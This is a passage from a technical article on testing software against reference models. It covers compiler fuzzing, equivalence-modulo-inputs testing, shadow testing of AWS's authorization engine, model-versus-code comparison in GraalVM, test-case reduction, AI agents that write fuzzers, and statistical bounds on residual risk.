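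The predictor is in effect a second implementation, but a much simpler one, because it only does arithmetic on known numbers, whereas the compiler has to produce code that works for any numbers. (YARPGen hides the numbers from the compiler by putting them in a separate file.) The same method can help test an ordinary program if constructing an input together with its answer is easier than computing the answer from the input. A program that factorises large numbers is ideal, because the generator can multiply two primes and use the product as the input and the primes as the answer. For the hotel program, the generator could choose the nights and their rates first and then write the booking, but its programmer has to interpret the price list and may misread it. A tester who already has an executable model gains little from this method, since the model supplies the answers.

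### Changes that must not matter

Le, Afshari and Su, in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, found another way to test a compiler without a rival. They run a program P on a set of inputs I and record which parts of it execute. Then they delete some of the parts that did not. The new program Q may behave differently from P in general, but not on these inputs:

for every i in I, Q(i) = P(i)

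Suppose P contains this function, and the program calls it only with `n` equal to 5:

`int f(int n) { if (n > 100) n = 0; return n + 1; }`

The assignment `n = 0` never runs, so the tester can delete it:

`int f(int n) { if (n > 100) ; return n + 1; }`

For 101, the first version returns 1 and the second returns 102, but for 5 both return 6. If the compiled versions return different results for 5, the compiler has a bug.

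Deleting code that never runs can expose compiler bugs. The compiler does not know which inputs will come, so it has to translate the whole function correctly, and a small deletion can make it optimise the rest quite differently. Le and colleagues took a program from GCC's test suite that every compiler they tried had handled correctly. One of its functions makes ten checks, each of which stops the program if it fails. None fails, so they could delete the stop instruction from five of them. This made the function short enough for Clang to copy it into the code that called it. There, two optimisations interfered with each other, and the compiled program no longer stored its data correctly.

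In eleven months, Le and colleagues reported 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM, most of them miscompilations. Like Yang and colleagues, they found none in the verified parts of CompCert. Sun, Le and Su later extended the method to code that does run (*Finding Compiler Bugs via Live Code Mutation*). The project's undated page at UC Davis lists 1,602 bugs in the two compilers, 1,007 of them fixed.

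The general idea is metamorphic testing, which Regehr, in *Finding Compiler Bugs by Removing Dead Code*, describes as a way to work around the lack of an oracle. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, or none. For example, adding an expired discount code to a hotel booking should leave the price unchanged. Theorems about a formal model are a good source of such rules. The Cedar team proved that the order of the policies doesn't matter, so a tester can shuffle them and run only the Rust code. But the method misses any mistake that affects both runs equally. If the program charges the wrong tax on every stay, the two prices will still match.

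### Steering towards rare cases

Uniformly random numbers would almost never trigger some compiler optimisations or hit the one division that overflows. For example, LLVM has an optimisation that shortens `(x + -1) - y` and applies only when the constant is −1. YARPGen therefore favours small numbers and numbers near the limits of each type. It also reuses earlier constants and their negatives, because some optimisations apply only if two constants are related. To vary its programs, it draws new probabilities for each one, so 85% of the variables may have the type `char` in one program and 3% in the next.

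This is the easiest technique to transfer. The tester needs a list of thresholds, preferably from both the requirements and the code, because a threshold that appears in only one of them may be the mistake. For the hotel program, the list would include a stay of one night and the last day of the high season. Combinations matter too, such as a guest who arrives on the day the discount code expires.

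A **grammar** guarantees that inputs with a complicated structure are well formed, but not that they are interesting. Vikram (2026), in *Fuzzing with Agents?*, describes a compiler for ChocoPy, a small version of Python in which programmers declare types. One of its checks runs only if a class inherits from another and both define a method of the same name. The grammar permits such programs, but random choices rarely produce one, so the generator has to create the two classes deliberately. Cedar's generators similarly construct policies that refer to data that exists. The tester therefore needs to know how the parts of an input depend on each other, as well as its format.

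**Coverage guidance**, which the Cedar team also used, finds some of this automatically, because the fuzzer makes small changes to inputs that have already reached new branches. The tester must add code that records the branches, which normally requires the source. The method also works badly on structured inputs if the fuzzer changes raw bytes, because most changes produce a syntax error. One remedy is to change the random numbers that a generator uses for its decisions, so that the result is still well formed.

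Vikram found that coverage guidance helped seven generators written by people reach 40% more branches on average. Almost all of this gain came from simple generators. One that produced random bytes for a decompression program gained 229%, while a sophisticated one for ChocoPy gained 3%. A more focused variant may be useful for reviewing a change to existing code. *Optimization-Directed Fuzzing for Continuous Translation Validation* (Kwon, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes Optimuzz, which aims its inputs at one chosen optimisation in a compiler.

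Coverage is an imperfect guide. When Yang and colleagues added 10,000 Csmith programs to GCC's test suite, branch coverage rose only from 46.3% to 47.1%, which they called a negative result. But Csmith found dozens of GCC bugs that the suite had missed, presumably because its programs exercised the same code with values and in combinations that the suite lacked.

### Recorded and live traffic

If people already use an older version of a program, the tester can use their real inputs as tests. AWS tested its rebuilt authorization engine with both generated and real requests. Chakarov and colleagues wrote the generators by hand so that requests would usually match the policies. After about three person-months of work, the generated tests covered 83% of the instructions and 72% of the branches, but they missed the seven differences that live requests later revealed. Besides the missing milliseconds,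 these differences involved unusual cases of wildcard matching and the representation of Unicode text.

The team ran this live comparison, known as shadow testing, throughout 2023. They raised the share of requests that both engines processed from 0.1% to 100% as differences became rarer, and went through eight versions of the new engine. The last version matched the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, about twelve days of traffic at a billion requests a second. After the launch, they ran the old engine as the shadow for a month, found no differences, and switched it off.

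Live traffic contains the combinations that customers use, including ones that no tester would think of. It also contains them in realistic proportions, so a difference that would affect many customers shows up quickly. However, many of the 10¹⁵ requests were presumably near-copies of each other, so they tested less than 10¹⁵ distinct requests would have.

Some inputs never occur in traffic. Nobody uses a feature before its launch, and customers learn to avoid requests that the old program rejects. Last year's hotel bookings, for example, contain no stays under next year's price list. For a security system, the most worrying gap is an attack that nobody has tried yet, because attackers look for requests that ordinary customers don't send. Chakarov and colleagues could tolerate these gaps better than most, because they had also proved that their implementation matched its specification for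 every input.

The method requires an old program whose behaviour people want to keep, and a new one that can run without side effects. An authorization engine meets the second requirement because it only returns an answer. A shadow copy of a hotel program that charges credit cards would charge every guest a second time, so the tester would first have to disconnect the payments. Recorded requests may also contain personal data. A newly written program has no traffic, so its tester has to rely on the other methods.

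### AI agents that write the fuzzer

Writing a good generator used to take an expert weeks or months, but AI agents have made generators much cheaper. Vikram gave agents running Claude Opus 4.5 at most an hour to write a generator for each of seven Java libraries. Each generator cost an average of $7.54 to $12.84, depending on the set-up. For four of the seven libraries, the agents' generators reached significantly more branches than those written by people. Coverage guidance did not significantly improve the agents' generators, probably because they already built valid inputs.

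The agents failed badly on BCEL, a library that reads compiled Java programs, where they reached 54% fewer branches than the human-written generator. That generator used the library's own functions to build valid files, while the agents assembled files byte by byte, and the library often rejected them at once. A tester can detect this kind of failure by checking what share of the generated inputs the program accepts.

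Language models can also write the test programs. In *FeatureFuzz*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models extract the features that triggered past compiler bugs, combine them in new ways and write programs that contain them. In 72 hours, this produced 122 bug reports for GCC and LLVM, of which the developers have confirmed 106. But FeatureFuzz looks only for compiler crashes, not wrong results. One of its programs crashes GCC partly because it reads past the end of an array. GCC should not crash on this program, but the program would be useless for comparing outputs because its behaviour is undefined.

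Lebar (2026) did look for wrong results, in *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*. In January, Lebar, who has worked on compilers for a decade, used OpenAI's Codex to build a fuzzer for part of LLVM and found five bugs in a few weeks. In May, Lebar used newer models to do the same for ptxas, NVIDIA's closed-source compiler for its graphics processors, and after three days had found 40 programs that ptxas miscompiled. A week later the count was about 80, though some probably share a cause. A fuzzer for LLVM's AMD graphics code found bugs at about the same rate.

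Lebar never looked at the fuzzer's code. The AI decided which instructions to test and which sequences were free of undefined behaviour. It also shortened each failing program, which often took an hour or more. After each bug, it changed the fuzzer so that it would not trigger the same bug again, which is tedious by hand but necessary if one cannot fix the compiler. The AMD and NVIDIA fuzzers together used about twice the weekly allowance of a $200-a-month subscription. A few days' work cost roughly $1,000 at pay-per-use prices.

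When the fuzzers slowed down, Lebar had up to 50 agents at a time read LLVM's source code to look for bugs. They reported one every four minutes in the AMD part and almost two a minute in the x86 part. This cost more than $10,000 in a few hours, and reviewing the reports became the bottleneck. Lebar had gone through only about 20% of the x86 reports when the article appeared. A fuzzer's report includes a program that demonstrably gives the wrong result, while an agent's report is an opinion about the code and is sometimes mistaken. The bugs the agents found were also less serious on average.

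However, one of the 30 or so bugs that Lebar had examined was very serious. LLVM could split an atomic store, a write to memory that other parts of a program must never see half-finished, into two ordinary stores. The resulting program would nearly always work but would occasionally corrupt data, and a fuzzer would have had great difficulty finding the bug. Lebar concluded that, given the budget, reading the code was the better method. A few days later, preliminary experiments with a newer model suggested that the cost per bug of medium or high severity had fallen to perhaps a fifth of what it had been, though this estimate was very uncertain.

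Triage takes less work if the agents must supply evidence that a machine can check. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026), a study of how compiler bugs affect Rust programs, describes agents that turn known LLVM bugs into Rust programs that trigger them. The researchers keep such a program only if it behaves differently under the faulty compiler and the repaired one when they run it themselves. For a new bug there is no repaired version yet, but a tester can still require an input on which the model and the code disagree before reading a report.

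## Choosing what to compare and finding which side is wrong

An input that triggers a fault reveals it only if the harness compares something the fault affects. When the harness reports a difference, the tester still has to find out whether the model, the code or the harness is wrong. Utting and colleagues faced both problems when they tested their Isabelle model of the GraalVM compiler against its Java code. They compared the two at three levels: single arithmetic operations, whole methods, and the compiler's optimisations.

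### From single operations to whole methods

The arithmetic tests use nine values for each number: the two smallest that its type allows, the two largest, and the whole numbers from −2 to 2. Most operations on two numbers therefore get 81 tests. Division gets 72, because the generator never divides by zero. Java computes the expected answer, and Isabelle checks that the model gives the same one.

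The team needed these tests more than once because they twice changed how the model represents integers, mainly to make proofs easier, and had to revise the operations each time. In one revision they corrected how the model shifts negative numbers to the right but forgot about positive ones, and they quickly found the mistake by running the tests.

To test whole methods, the team reused GraalVM's unit tests. Many of these run a Java method twice, first compiled without optimisation and then with it, and check that the results match. The team added a third run, in the Isabelle model. GraalVM represents a method as a graph whose nodes stand for operations, values and branches. A translator converts this graph into Isabelle's notation.

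After repairs, the model passed 2,538 of the 2,544 translated tests. The other six involve calls where the type of an object decides which method runs, and the model has no information about how types are related. The 99.8% pass rate applies only to the part of the compiler that the team modelled. GraalVM has hundreds of kinds of node, but the model supports about 50, and the harness skips any method that contains another kind. The team also left out floating-point numbers and threads.

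### Two routes to the same graph

An optimisation should turn a program into another with the same results. Comparing results therefore can't show whether the model performs the same optimisation as the compiler, so the team compared graphs instead. Let g be the graph of a program, J an optimisation in GraalVM's Java code, M the same optimisation as modelled in Isabelle, and e the translator, which encodes a GraalVM graph in Isabelle. The test is whether

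M(e(g)) ≈ e(J(g))

Encoding the program and then optimising it in Isabelle must give the same graph as optimising it in Java and then encoding it. The sign ≈ means the two graphs have the same structure, although their nodes may be numbered differently.

The team's example is a method that checks the same condition twice:

`if (a > b) { if (a > b) return 1; } return 2;`

Whenever the program reaches the inner condition, `a > b` must be true. A phase of the compiler called conditional elimination therefore replaces it with a constant:

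`if (a > b) { if (true) return 1; } return 2;`

A later phase, canonicalisation, removes the pointless check:

`if (a > b) return 1; return 2;`

In the original graph, node 13 is the inner `if`, and it points to node 4, which holds the comparison. Conditional elimination adds a node for the constant `true` and makes node 13 point to it. GraalVM numbers the new node 19, but the graphs would still match if the model numbered it 20. They would not match if the model left node 13 pointing to the comparison, even though both programs return the same result for every `a` and `b`.

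The team tests the two phases separately, which makes a failure easier to locate. This also lets them test conditional elimination before they have modelled all of the hundreds of canonicalisation rules.

A match between the two graphs shows only that the model describes what GraalVM does to this program. The proof has to show that the optimisation preserves the meaning of every program. Both routes use the same translator, so a mistake in it can change both graphs in the same way and go unnoticed.

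### Where the faults lay

The three levels of testing exposed faults in several places:

| Location | Examples |
|---|---|
| Model of how programs run | Division and "less than" treated numbers as unsigned; the results of function calls got lost |
| Model of the optimisation | It overlooked that a condition is false in the "else" branch; it assumed that each start of a block has its own end, though GraalVM merges some ends |
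| Translator | It left out the starting values of static fields, which are variables that belong to a whole class; it did not widen small integers to 32 bits |
| Test generator | It put division where the model could not carry it out; it ran one optimisation phase too many |
| Features left out | Calls that depend on an object's type; floating-point numbers; threads; unusual Unicode characters |

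None of these is a wrong result from GraalVM, which is hardly surprising because the compiler had already passed its own unit tests and the model was new.

The number of failures was a poor guide to the number of faults. At first, 97% of the translated methods that return true or false failed, all because GraalVM stores such values sometimes in one bit and sometimes in 32. A single change to the translator fixed them.

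The extra optimisation phase, canonicalisation, had a worse effect because it led to an error in the model. The team wrote the model of conditional elimination alongside its tests, and the expected graphs in those tests had also been through canonicalisation. As a result, the model also removed pointless branches, which conditional elimination in GraalVM does not do. The team discovered this only after generating more tests.

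The tests missed one fault, an off-by-one error in the model of conditional elimination. Conditional elimination recognises a redundant condition using either a list of conditions that must be true or false at the current point or a range of possible values for each number. The error was in how the model narrowed these ranges.

Suppose a program checks `x < 10` and then, inside that branch, checks `x > 9`. The largest possible value of `x` is 9, so the inner condition is always false. A model that puts the limit at 10 does not detect this and leaves the condition in place. But if the program repeats `x < 10`, the list of conditions is enough and the faulty range makes no difference. The list was enough in all of GraalVM's unit tests, so the graphs matched. Somebody found the error only by reading the model.

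The team then wrote a test that did depend on the ranges, and it exposed another difference. The corrected model eliminated a condition that GraalVM left in place, because GraalVM narrowed the original range each time instead of the latest one. GraalVM had missed an optimisation, which does not make its output wrong.

### What counts as the same result

Comparing the ranges as well as the finished graphs would probably have exposed the off-by-one error earlier. **Intermediate results** can reveal faults that later steps hide, and they show roughly where a fault lies. For this reason, testers of the CompCert compiler port described in *CompCert4Lean* (2026) compared the intermediate code after every stage. *Python Code Generation for Isabelle/HOL* (2026) reports a similar test of verified search trees and heaps from Isabelle against established Python libraries, using 300 random sequences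 of up to 60 operations. The testers compared the two sides after every operation and found no differences. A single comparison at the end could miss a wrongly stored item that a later operation deletes.

The drawback is that two correct programs may work differently inside. A model of the hotel program might add up the nightly rates one at a time, while the code looks up a weekly rate first. The tester can still compare everything the program leaves behind, such as the bookings it stores. For example, Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, has a harness in *diff_spec.rs* that compares it with a verified interpreter written in Isabelle. The harness can read the memory and global variables on each side as well as the returned values.

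Exact equality is the safest rule where possible, because any leeway can hide a fault. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) describes a language for AI agents that do science, with a reference version in Lean and a separate implementation in Haskell. The test harness requires both to produce byte-identical reports and exit codes. The two implementations agreed on 673 ordinary inputs and 66 malformed ones.

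Comparing **floating-point numbers** often requires a tolerance, because they are rounded at every step. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives either 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on the order. The tester should base the tolerance on the expected rounding error, not on whatever makes the tests pass. For hotel prices, a tolerance of one euro would hide a missing fee of 50 cents.

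NaN ("not a number"), the result of operations such as taking the square root of a negative number, also complicates comparison because many different bit patterns represent it. A discussion archived by the Bytecode Alliance (2022), the organisation behind Wasmtime, describes a case where the harness reported a difference between two NaN results because their bits differed. Processors also produce different patterns, since x86 sets the sign bit of a NaN and ARM does not. The developers therefore convert every NaN to one standard pattern before comparing, which the Wasmtime developer alexcrichton (2025), in *Canonicalize NaN in cranelift-fuzzgen*, called the only reliable method.

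**Errors** are usually best compared by kind, because two programs may both refuse a booking with no guests but word the message differently. Wasmtime's *diff_v8.rs*, which compares Wasmtime with Google's V8 engine, accepts either of two phrases as a sign that a program read outside its memory. In the comparison with the Isabelle interpreter, the function that should match the errors contains only a to-do note, so two quite different errors count as agreement.

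**Time-outs and memory limits** depend more on the machine than on the program's meaning. Wasmtime once ran out of memory when a second interpreter did not, so their memories ended up with different lengths. The harness now discards such tests (alexcrichton, 2023, *Fix differential fuzzing when Wasmtim*). Similarly, Isabelle was too slow to run a method that loops 100,000 times, so Utting and colleagues set it aside after it passed with 100 loops. But one of Cedar's bugs was an endless loop, which a harness that silently discards every time-out would never report. It is safer to count the discarded tests and rerun some of them with a higher limit.

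**Ordering** should count only if somebody relies on it. If a search for free rooms may list them in any order, the harness can sort both lists before comparing them. The tester should check the requirements first, because the order may matter. Since 2015, the JavaScript standard has prescribed the order in which an object lists its properties. In a study described below, Park, An and colleagues found faults in the standard, 12 of which concerned this order.

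### Several permitted answers

Sorting or rounding both results is not always enough. *SibylFS* (Ridge, Sheets and colleagues, 2015) presents a formal model of file systems, the parts of operating systems that manage files. If a program tries to rename a file to the name of a directory that isn't empty, the POSIX standard for operating systems permits any of three error codes. Which one appears depends on the order in which the file system runs its checks.

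The model therefore computes all the permitted results, and the harness checks that the actual one is among them. In one test, a file system returned "operation not permitted" when the model allowed only "already exists" and "directory not empty", so the harness reported an error.

This gets harder when an early choice affects later results. Suppose one program lists a directory while another adds and deletes files. Any file that stays there throughout must appear exactly once, but a file added or deleted in the meantime may or may not appear. Ridge and colleagues therefore keep a set of all the states the file system might be in. After each result, the harness drops the states inconsistent with it. If none remain, the file system has done something the model forbids. This can be fast if the model's designers plan for it, and the harness checks about 20,000 test runs in a minute on a four-core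 machine.

Another solution is to write two models. *A Two-Phase Infinite/Finite Low-Level Memory Model* (Beck, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) describes the LLVM compiler's intermediate language in Coq in two versions. The first allows every permitted behaviour, while the second can be run and makes a fixed choice wherever the first allows several. The paper proves that the executable version always does something the first permits, unless the program has undefined behaviour. A tester can therefore run the executable version first, and consult the more general one only when the result differs from the compiled program's.

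### False alarms from undefined behaviour

Generators such as Csmith avoid undefined behaviour when they write a C program, but it can return when the tester shortens a failing program to find the cause. Regehr, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs*, give this example:

`int x; x = 2; return x + 1;`

Suppose a program correctly returns 3 when built with one compiler but returns something else when built with another that has a bug. A tool that shortens the program may delete `x = 2`, so that the program reads a variable that has no value, which is undefined behaviour. The results still differ, so the shorter program looks like a better example of the bug. Regehr and colleagues found that the shorter program also returns different results under GCC and Clang, which don't have the original bug. They cite the makers of the Keil C compiler, who stated that fewer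 than 1% of the bug reports they received described real bugs.

Sanitizers, which are compiler options that add run-time checks to a program, catch many of these cases. UBSan detects errors such as overflow in signed arithmetic, ASan access to memory outside an array, and MSan the use of variables that have no value. The tester runs the failing program with these checks and discards it if they report anything.

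Sanitizers do not catch everything, however. *Isolating a Free-Range Miscompilation* describes several tries at shortening a test that an old version of LLVM miscompiled. The test came from GMP, a library for very large numbers. With no check for undefined behaviour, the result was a 1-kilobyte program that wrote outside an array, so it could not show that the compiler was wrong. With UBSan and ASan, the shortened programs still tended to contain other undefined behaviour. Tis-interpreter, a much stricter tool that runs C programs step by step, solved the problem. Each check took almost 40 seconds, but the test shrank from 800 kilobytes to under 4.

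Forbidden inputs cause the same problem in ordinary programs. If a tool shortens a hotel booking by deleting the departure date, the model and the code may well produce different results for the shortened booking. The harness should check that each shortened booking is still a permitted input.

### Working through a disagreement

The following procedure applies to compilers and to ordinary programs:

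1. **Reproduce it.** Save the input, the versions of both programs and their settings, and run both again. If the difference comes and goes, look for a program that reads the clock, uses random numbers or runs several tasks at once.

2. **Shrink the input automatically.** The standard method, delta debugging, deletes a large piece of the input and reruns the comparison. If the disagreement remains, the piece stays out; otherwise it goes back in. When no piece of that size can go, the tool tries smaller ones. C-Reduce, which Regehr and colleagues developed for C, also makes changes that simple deletion cannot, such as removing an argument from a function and from every call to it. It typically reduces Csmith programs of 37 to 297 kilobytes to less than half a kilobyte.

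3. **Find out what the right answer is.** Look in the written standard or the requirements first. If they are unclear, a third implementation can help.

4. **Assign the fault.** It may lie in the code, the model, the translation between them, the generator or the requirements. Sometimes nobody has decided what the answer should be, as with Cedar's string lengths.

5. **Keep the shortened input as a regression test**, together with the answer from step 3, and run it whenever either side changes.

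The tool in step 2 needs a precise test to decide which shortened inputs to keep. *Design and Evolution of C-Reduce (Part 1)* warns that C-Reduce will probably find any loophole in this test, and that it is easy to write a test that accepts an empty file. For the hotel program, "the results differ" is too vague, because the tool could start with a wrong discount and end with an unrelated difference in an error message. A better test is "both programs accept the booking and their prices differ".

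AI agents can now shrink programs further than C-Reduce. In *Semantic-aware and Self-improving Program Reduction via Agentic Large Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyze each failing program and propose simplifications. In one program, the model identified a variable that always had the value 165 and removed the code that depended on it. The harness accepts a proposal only after checking that the bug still occurs, so a mistaken proposal wastes time but does no harm. On C programs, the results were 39% smaller than those of the best existing tool.

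A long run may produce hundreds of failing inputs with only a few causes. Shortened inputs for the same bug often look alike, which helps the tester group them. If older versions of the program are available, the tester can also search for the change that introduced each failure. *On the Feasibility of Deduplicating Compiler Bugs with Bisection* (2025) reports that this method identified most of the distinct bugs in a collection of failing programs for GCC 4.3.0.

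For step 3, *JEST* (Park, An and colleagues, 2021) measured how reliably a majority shows which side is wrong. It extracted an executable model from the JavaScript standard, used the model to predict the results of small programs, and ran those programs on four JavaScript engines. The engines were at fault in all 44 bugs where only one or two of them contradicted the model, and the standard was at fault in all 27 where three or four did.

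One mistake in the standard concerned comparing a number with an object. JavaScript first converts the object to a simple value, and this conversion can fail with an error. Under a literal reading of the standard, the comparison ignores the error and returns "false", but real engines report the error. The mistake had been in the standard for almost five years.

A majority is good evidence only if the implementations are reasonably independent. Park and colleagues found two bugs in V8, and in both cases its developers had followed a mistake in the standard. A tester comparing only V8 and the model would have seen them agree.

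### Changing the model to match the code

Editing the model to match the code is the quickest way to end a disagreement between them, but if the tester does this without checking which is right, the model takes on the code's faults, just as an extracted model does.

When Ridge and colleagues first ran their tests on Apple's OS X, thousands of results contradicted their model of POSIX, about 5,000 of them for the function that opens files. They spent four to six weeks working out why. They then added a separate OS X version of the model instead of taking the shortcut of loosening the POSIX one, so a tester can see when a result is normal for OS X but violates the standard.

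When the GraalVM team changes its model to match the Java code, the risk of hiding a fault depends on which part of the model they change. If they copy a faulty optimisation into the model, they should be unable to prove that it preserves a program's meaning, which exposes the fault. If they instead change the definition of what programs mean, the proof may succeed even though the optimisation is wrong. They should therefore change such a definition only for a reason independent of the code, such as a passage in the Java specification.

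## How much a run without differences shows

After a tester has resolved every disagreement, the next run may produce none. How much that shows depends on the number of tests, how the generator chose the inputs, and whether the harness would have detected a fault.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a randomly generated test reveals a disagreement. If the tests are independent, all n of them agree with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean run, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

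(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a disagreement, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that p is at most about 3/n, a bound statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. Doctors use the rule too. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, takes it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. A surgeon who has performed an operation 300 times without a certain complication can conclude only that the complication's rate is probably below 1%.

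Each run on a C compiler that Anthropic's Claude wrote had 200,000 tests, which gives a bound of 1.5 in 100,000. A run of that size can easily miss rarer faults. If one input in a million triggers a fault, the probability that all 200,000 tests miss it is (1 − 0.000001)²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 82%. It takes about three million tests to have a 95% chance of catching it. Even 100 million tests, roughly what the Cedar team runs in a night, would have about a 90% chance of missing a fault triggered by one input in a billion.

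Whether a bound is low enough depends on how heavily people use the program. AWS's rebuilt authorization engine agreed with the old one on 10¹⁵ live requests. The engine handles about a billion requests a second, so even if those requests had been independent, the rule of three would allow up to one wrong decision every four days.

### When the bound applies

The bound holds only for inputs drawn the way the generator draws them. Suppose the hotel generator never produces a stay over New Year's Eve, and the program misprices every such stay. If 2% of real bookings include that night, 2% of real prices are wrong, however many clean tests the tester has run. Cedar's faulty `in` operation went undetected in daily testing for a similar reason.

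The tests also have to be independent. Rerunning saved inputs does not increase n, and each near-copy of an earlier input adds less than one to it. Strictly speaking, n also restarts from zero whenever somebody changes either program, because the earlier tests ran a different version.

Coverage-guided fuzzing violates the independence assumption, since the fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, point out that later tests are therefore more likely to find a particular error than earlier ones, so formulas that treat all tests alike underestimate the remaining risk. An engineer who relies on these formulas may need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

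A simple remedy is to use coverage guidance to look for bugs, then run a separate batch without it to calculate the bound. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) turned off the coverage guidance of the fuzzer AFL++ for most of their experiments. They also turned off a stage that changes inputs in a fixed order, because those inputs are not independent either.

### Behaviour seen only once

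The rule of three uses only the number of tests. A tester can learn more by recording what each test made the program do. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares this to surveying insects in a rainforest. An ecologist who has caught many species exactly once has probably missed many more. In testing, a "species" can be a path through the program, together with whether the program crashed.

Let f₁ be the number of behaviours that exactly one test has shown. The Good-Turing estimator is then

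chance that the next test shows a new behaviour ≈ f₁/n

According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed such estimators while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher.

Suppose 10,000 random bookings take 60 different paths through the hotel program, and 12 of those paths occur only once. The chance that the next booking takes a new path is then about 12 in 10,000, or 0.12%. If the tester counts a disagreement as a separate behaviour, the first disagreement would also be new, so 0.12% is a rough upper limit on the chance that the next test reveals one.

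Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once. Dividing 447 by the number of inputs gives an estimated chance of about 7 in a million that the next input takes a new path. After a day and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to 8 in 10 million. The expected wait for a new path had risen from about a minute and a half to 15 minutes.

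This is usually a much looser limit on disagreements than 3/n, which is about 5 in 100 million for 63.6 million independent tests. The estimator is more useful for judging how much behaviour the generator can reach but has not yet reached. It gives no information about behaviour the generator can never produce.

Counting individual pieces of code instead of whole paths can make the estimate far too high, because one test may reach hundreds of new pieces at once. In an example by Lee and Böhme, the hundredth test enters a new part of a program. This leaves 1,021 pieces of code that only one test has run, and the formula gives an impossible probability of 10.21. They instead count the tests that ran at least one such piece. Three of the 100 tests did, so the estimate is 3%.

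In one 24-hour run on the font library FreeType, 59 tests each reached code that no other test had reached, 425 pieces in total. When Lee and Böhme then doubled the total number of tests, 58 of the added tests reached new code, almost exactly as predicted. The method did worse on the image library libpng, where after six hours it predicted that nine more tests would reach new code and only one did.

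### Coverage as a stopping rule

Many testers stop when their tests no longer reach new code. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of stopping when a fuzzer finds fewer than 10 new branches in 15 minutes. This is a reasonable way to decide when more tests of the same kind are no longer worth running.

The time since the last discovery, however, is a poor guide to how much a run has left to find. Twelve hours into Böhme's run, AFL had found no new path for 18 minutes. At 24 hours, it had found one 31 seconds earlier. A tester going by these times might have stopped at 12 hours but continued at 24. Böhme estimated from the rare paths that after 12 hours AFL had found 78% of the paths it could reach, and after 24 hours 98%. Another six days raised this only to 99.7%.

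Such percentages may be too optimistic, because estimates of how much code a fuzzer can reach tend to be too low. Some researchers have suggested waiting until the number of pieces of code reached exactly once equals the number reached exactly twice, when the estimates should become reliable. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues have published a plan to test this idea, but no results yet, in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (2026).

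Running a line does not show that it is correct. Every test of 32-bit division runs the same line, for example, but only one pair of numbers overflows, so tests can cover the line and still miss the overflow. Coverage often reaches its maximum quickly, and *Mutation Analysis* (2022) describes adequate coverage as necessary but not sufficient for finding every bug.

Code coverage also cannot reveal a missing line. If the hotel program should charge no city tax for children but has no rule for them, tests without children can still reach 100% of its lines. The model may contain that rule, so the tester should measure coverage of the model as well as the code.

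### Attackers choose their inputs

So far, p has been a rate for inputs drawn at random. An attacker looks for the one input that causes harm and can then reuse it at will. Random tests would almost never hit the one division that overflows, but anyone who knows about it can type it in. In a program that decides who may open a file, a fault that affects one request in a billion is serious if an attacker can construct that request.

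*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests interpreting residual risk as the probability that an attacker finds a vulnerability the assessor missed, provided that the attacker has no more resources and no better fuzzer than the assessor. This condition is hard to guarantee because attackers may have larger budgets, and they may read the code instead of fuzzing it, which is how Lebar's AI agents found the split atomic store in LLVM.

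A low disagreement rate is therefore weak evidence of security. Some of the tests should use inputs an attacker might try, such as malformed text, values at the limits, and requests that differ from a permitted one in a single detail. For the most important rules, a proof is better, because it covers the inputs an attacker chooses as well as random ones.

### Planting faults

A run can also be clean because the harness is unable to notice a fault. The tester can check this by making mutants:

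1. Copy one of the programs and make one small change, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or deleting a statement.
2. Run the usual inputs through the usual comparison.
3. Record whether the harness reports a disagreement, and on how many inputs.
4. Repeat this with other kinds of change throughout the code, the model and the translation between them.

The third step includes counting the inputs that catch each mutant, because a mutant that only one test in 200,000 catches was nearly missed. In CompCert4Lean, 179 of 180 test programs caught one mutant, and only 27 caught another.

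The total can hide a weak spot, so it helps to break the results down by location. For the hotel program, they might look like this:

| Location of the planted faults | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly rates | 60 | 58 |
| Discount codes | 25 | 22 |
| Cancellations | 15 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 82 |

This harness catches 82 of 100 faults overall but would miss most faults in cancellations. A similar table by kind of change might show that the harness catches wrong calculations but misses deleted checks.

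*Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (Görz et al., 2022) tested four fuzzers on 141,278 mutations in seven programs. The best, AFL++, reached 30.9% of the mutations and caught 28.3% of those it reached, or 8.8% of all. The fuzzers relied on general signs of failure such as crashes. Görz and colleagues examined missed mutations by hand and found that few could have caused a crash, but most still changed the program's behaviour. This supports differential testing, because comparing the results with those of a correct program could catch many of these mutations.

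The experiment took about four years of processor time per fuzzer, but a tester with one program can plant just a random sample of faults. Rerunning saved inputs on each resulting mutant is usually enough. Inputs that AFL++ had generated for the unchanged program caught 94.4% of the mutants it caught in total.

If a mutant survives, the tester should first check whether any test ran the changed code. If none did, or if the tests ran it only with values that don't reveal the change, the inputs are too weak and the generator needs improvement.

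If the change did affect the program's internal values, **the comparison may be too coarse**. In the hotel example, the harness might compare prices but not refunds, or allow differences of up to one euro. The remedy is to compare more values or to compare them more strictly.

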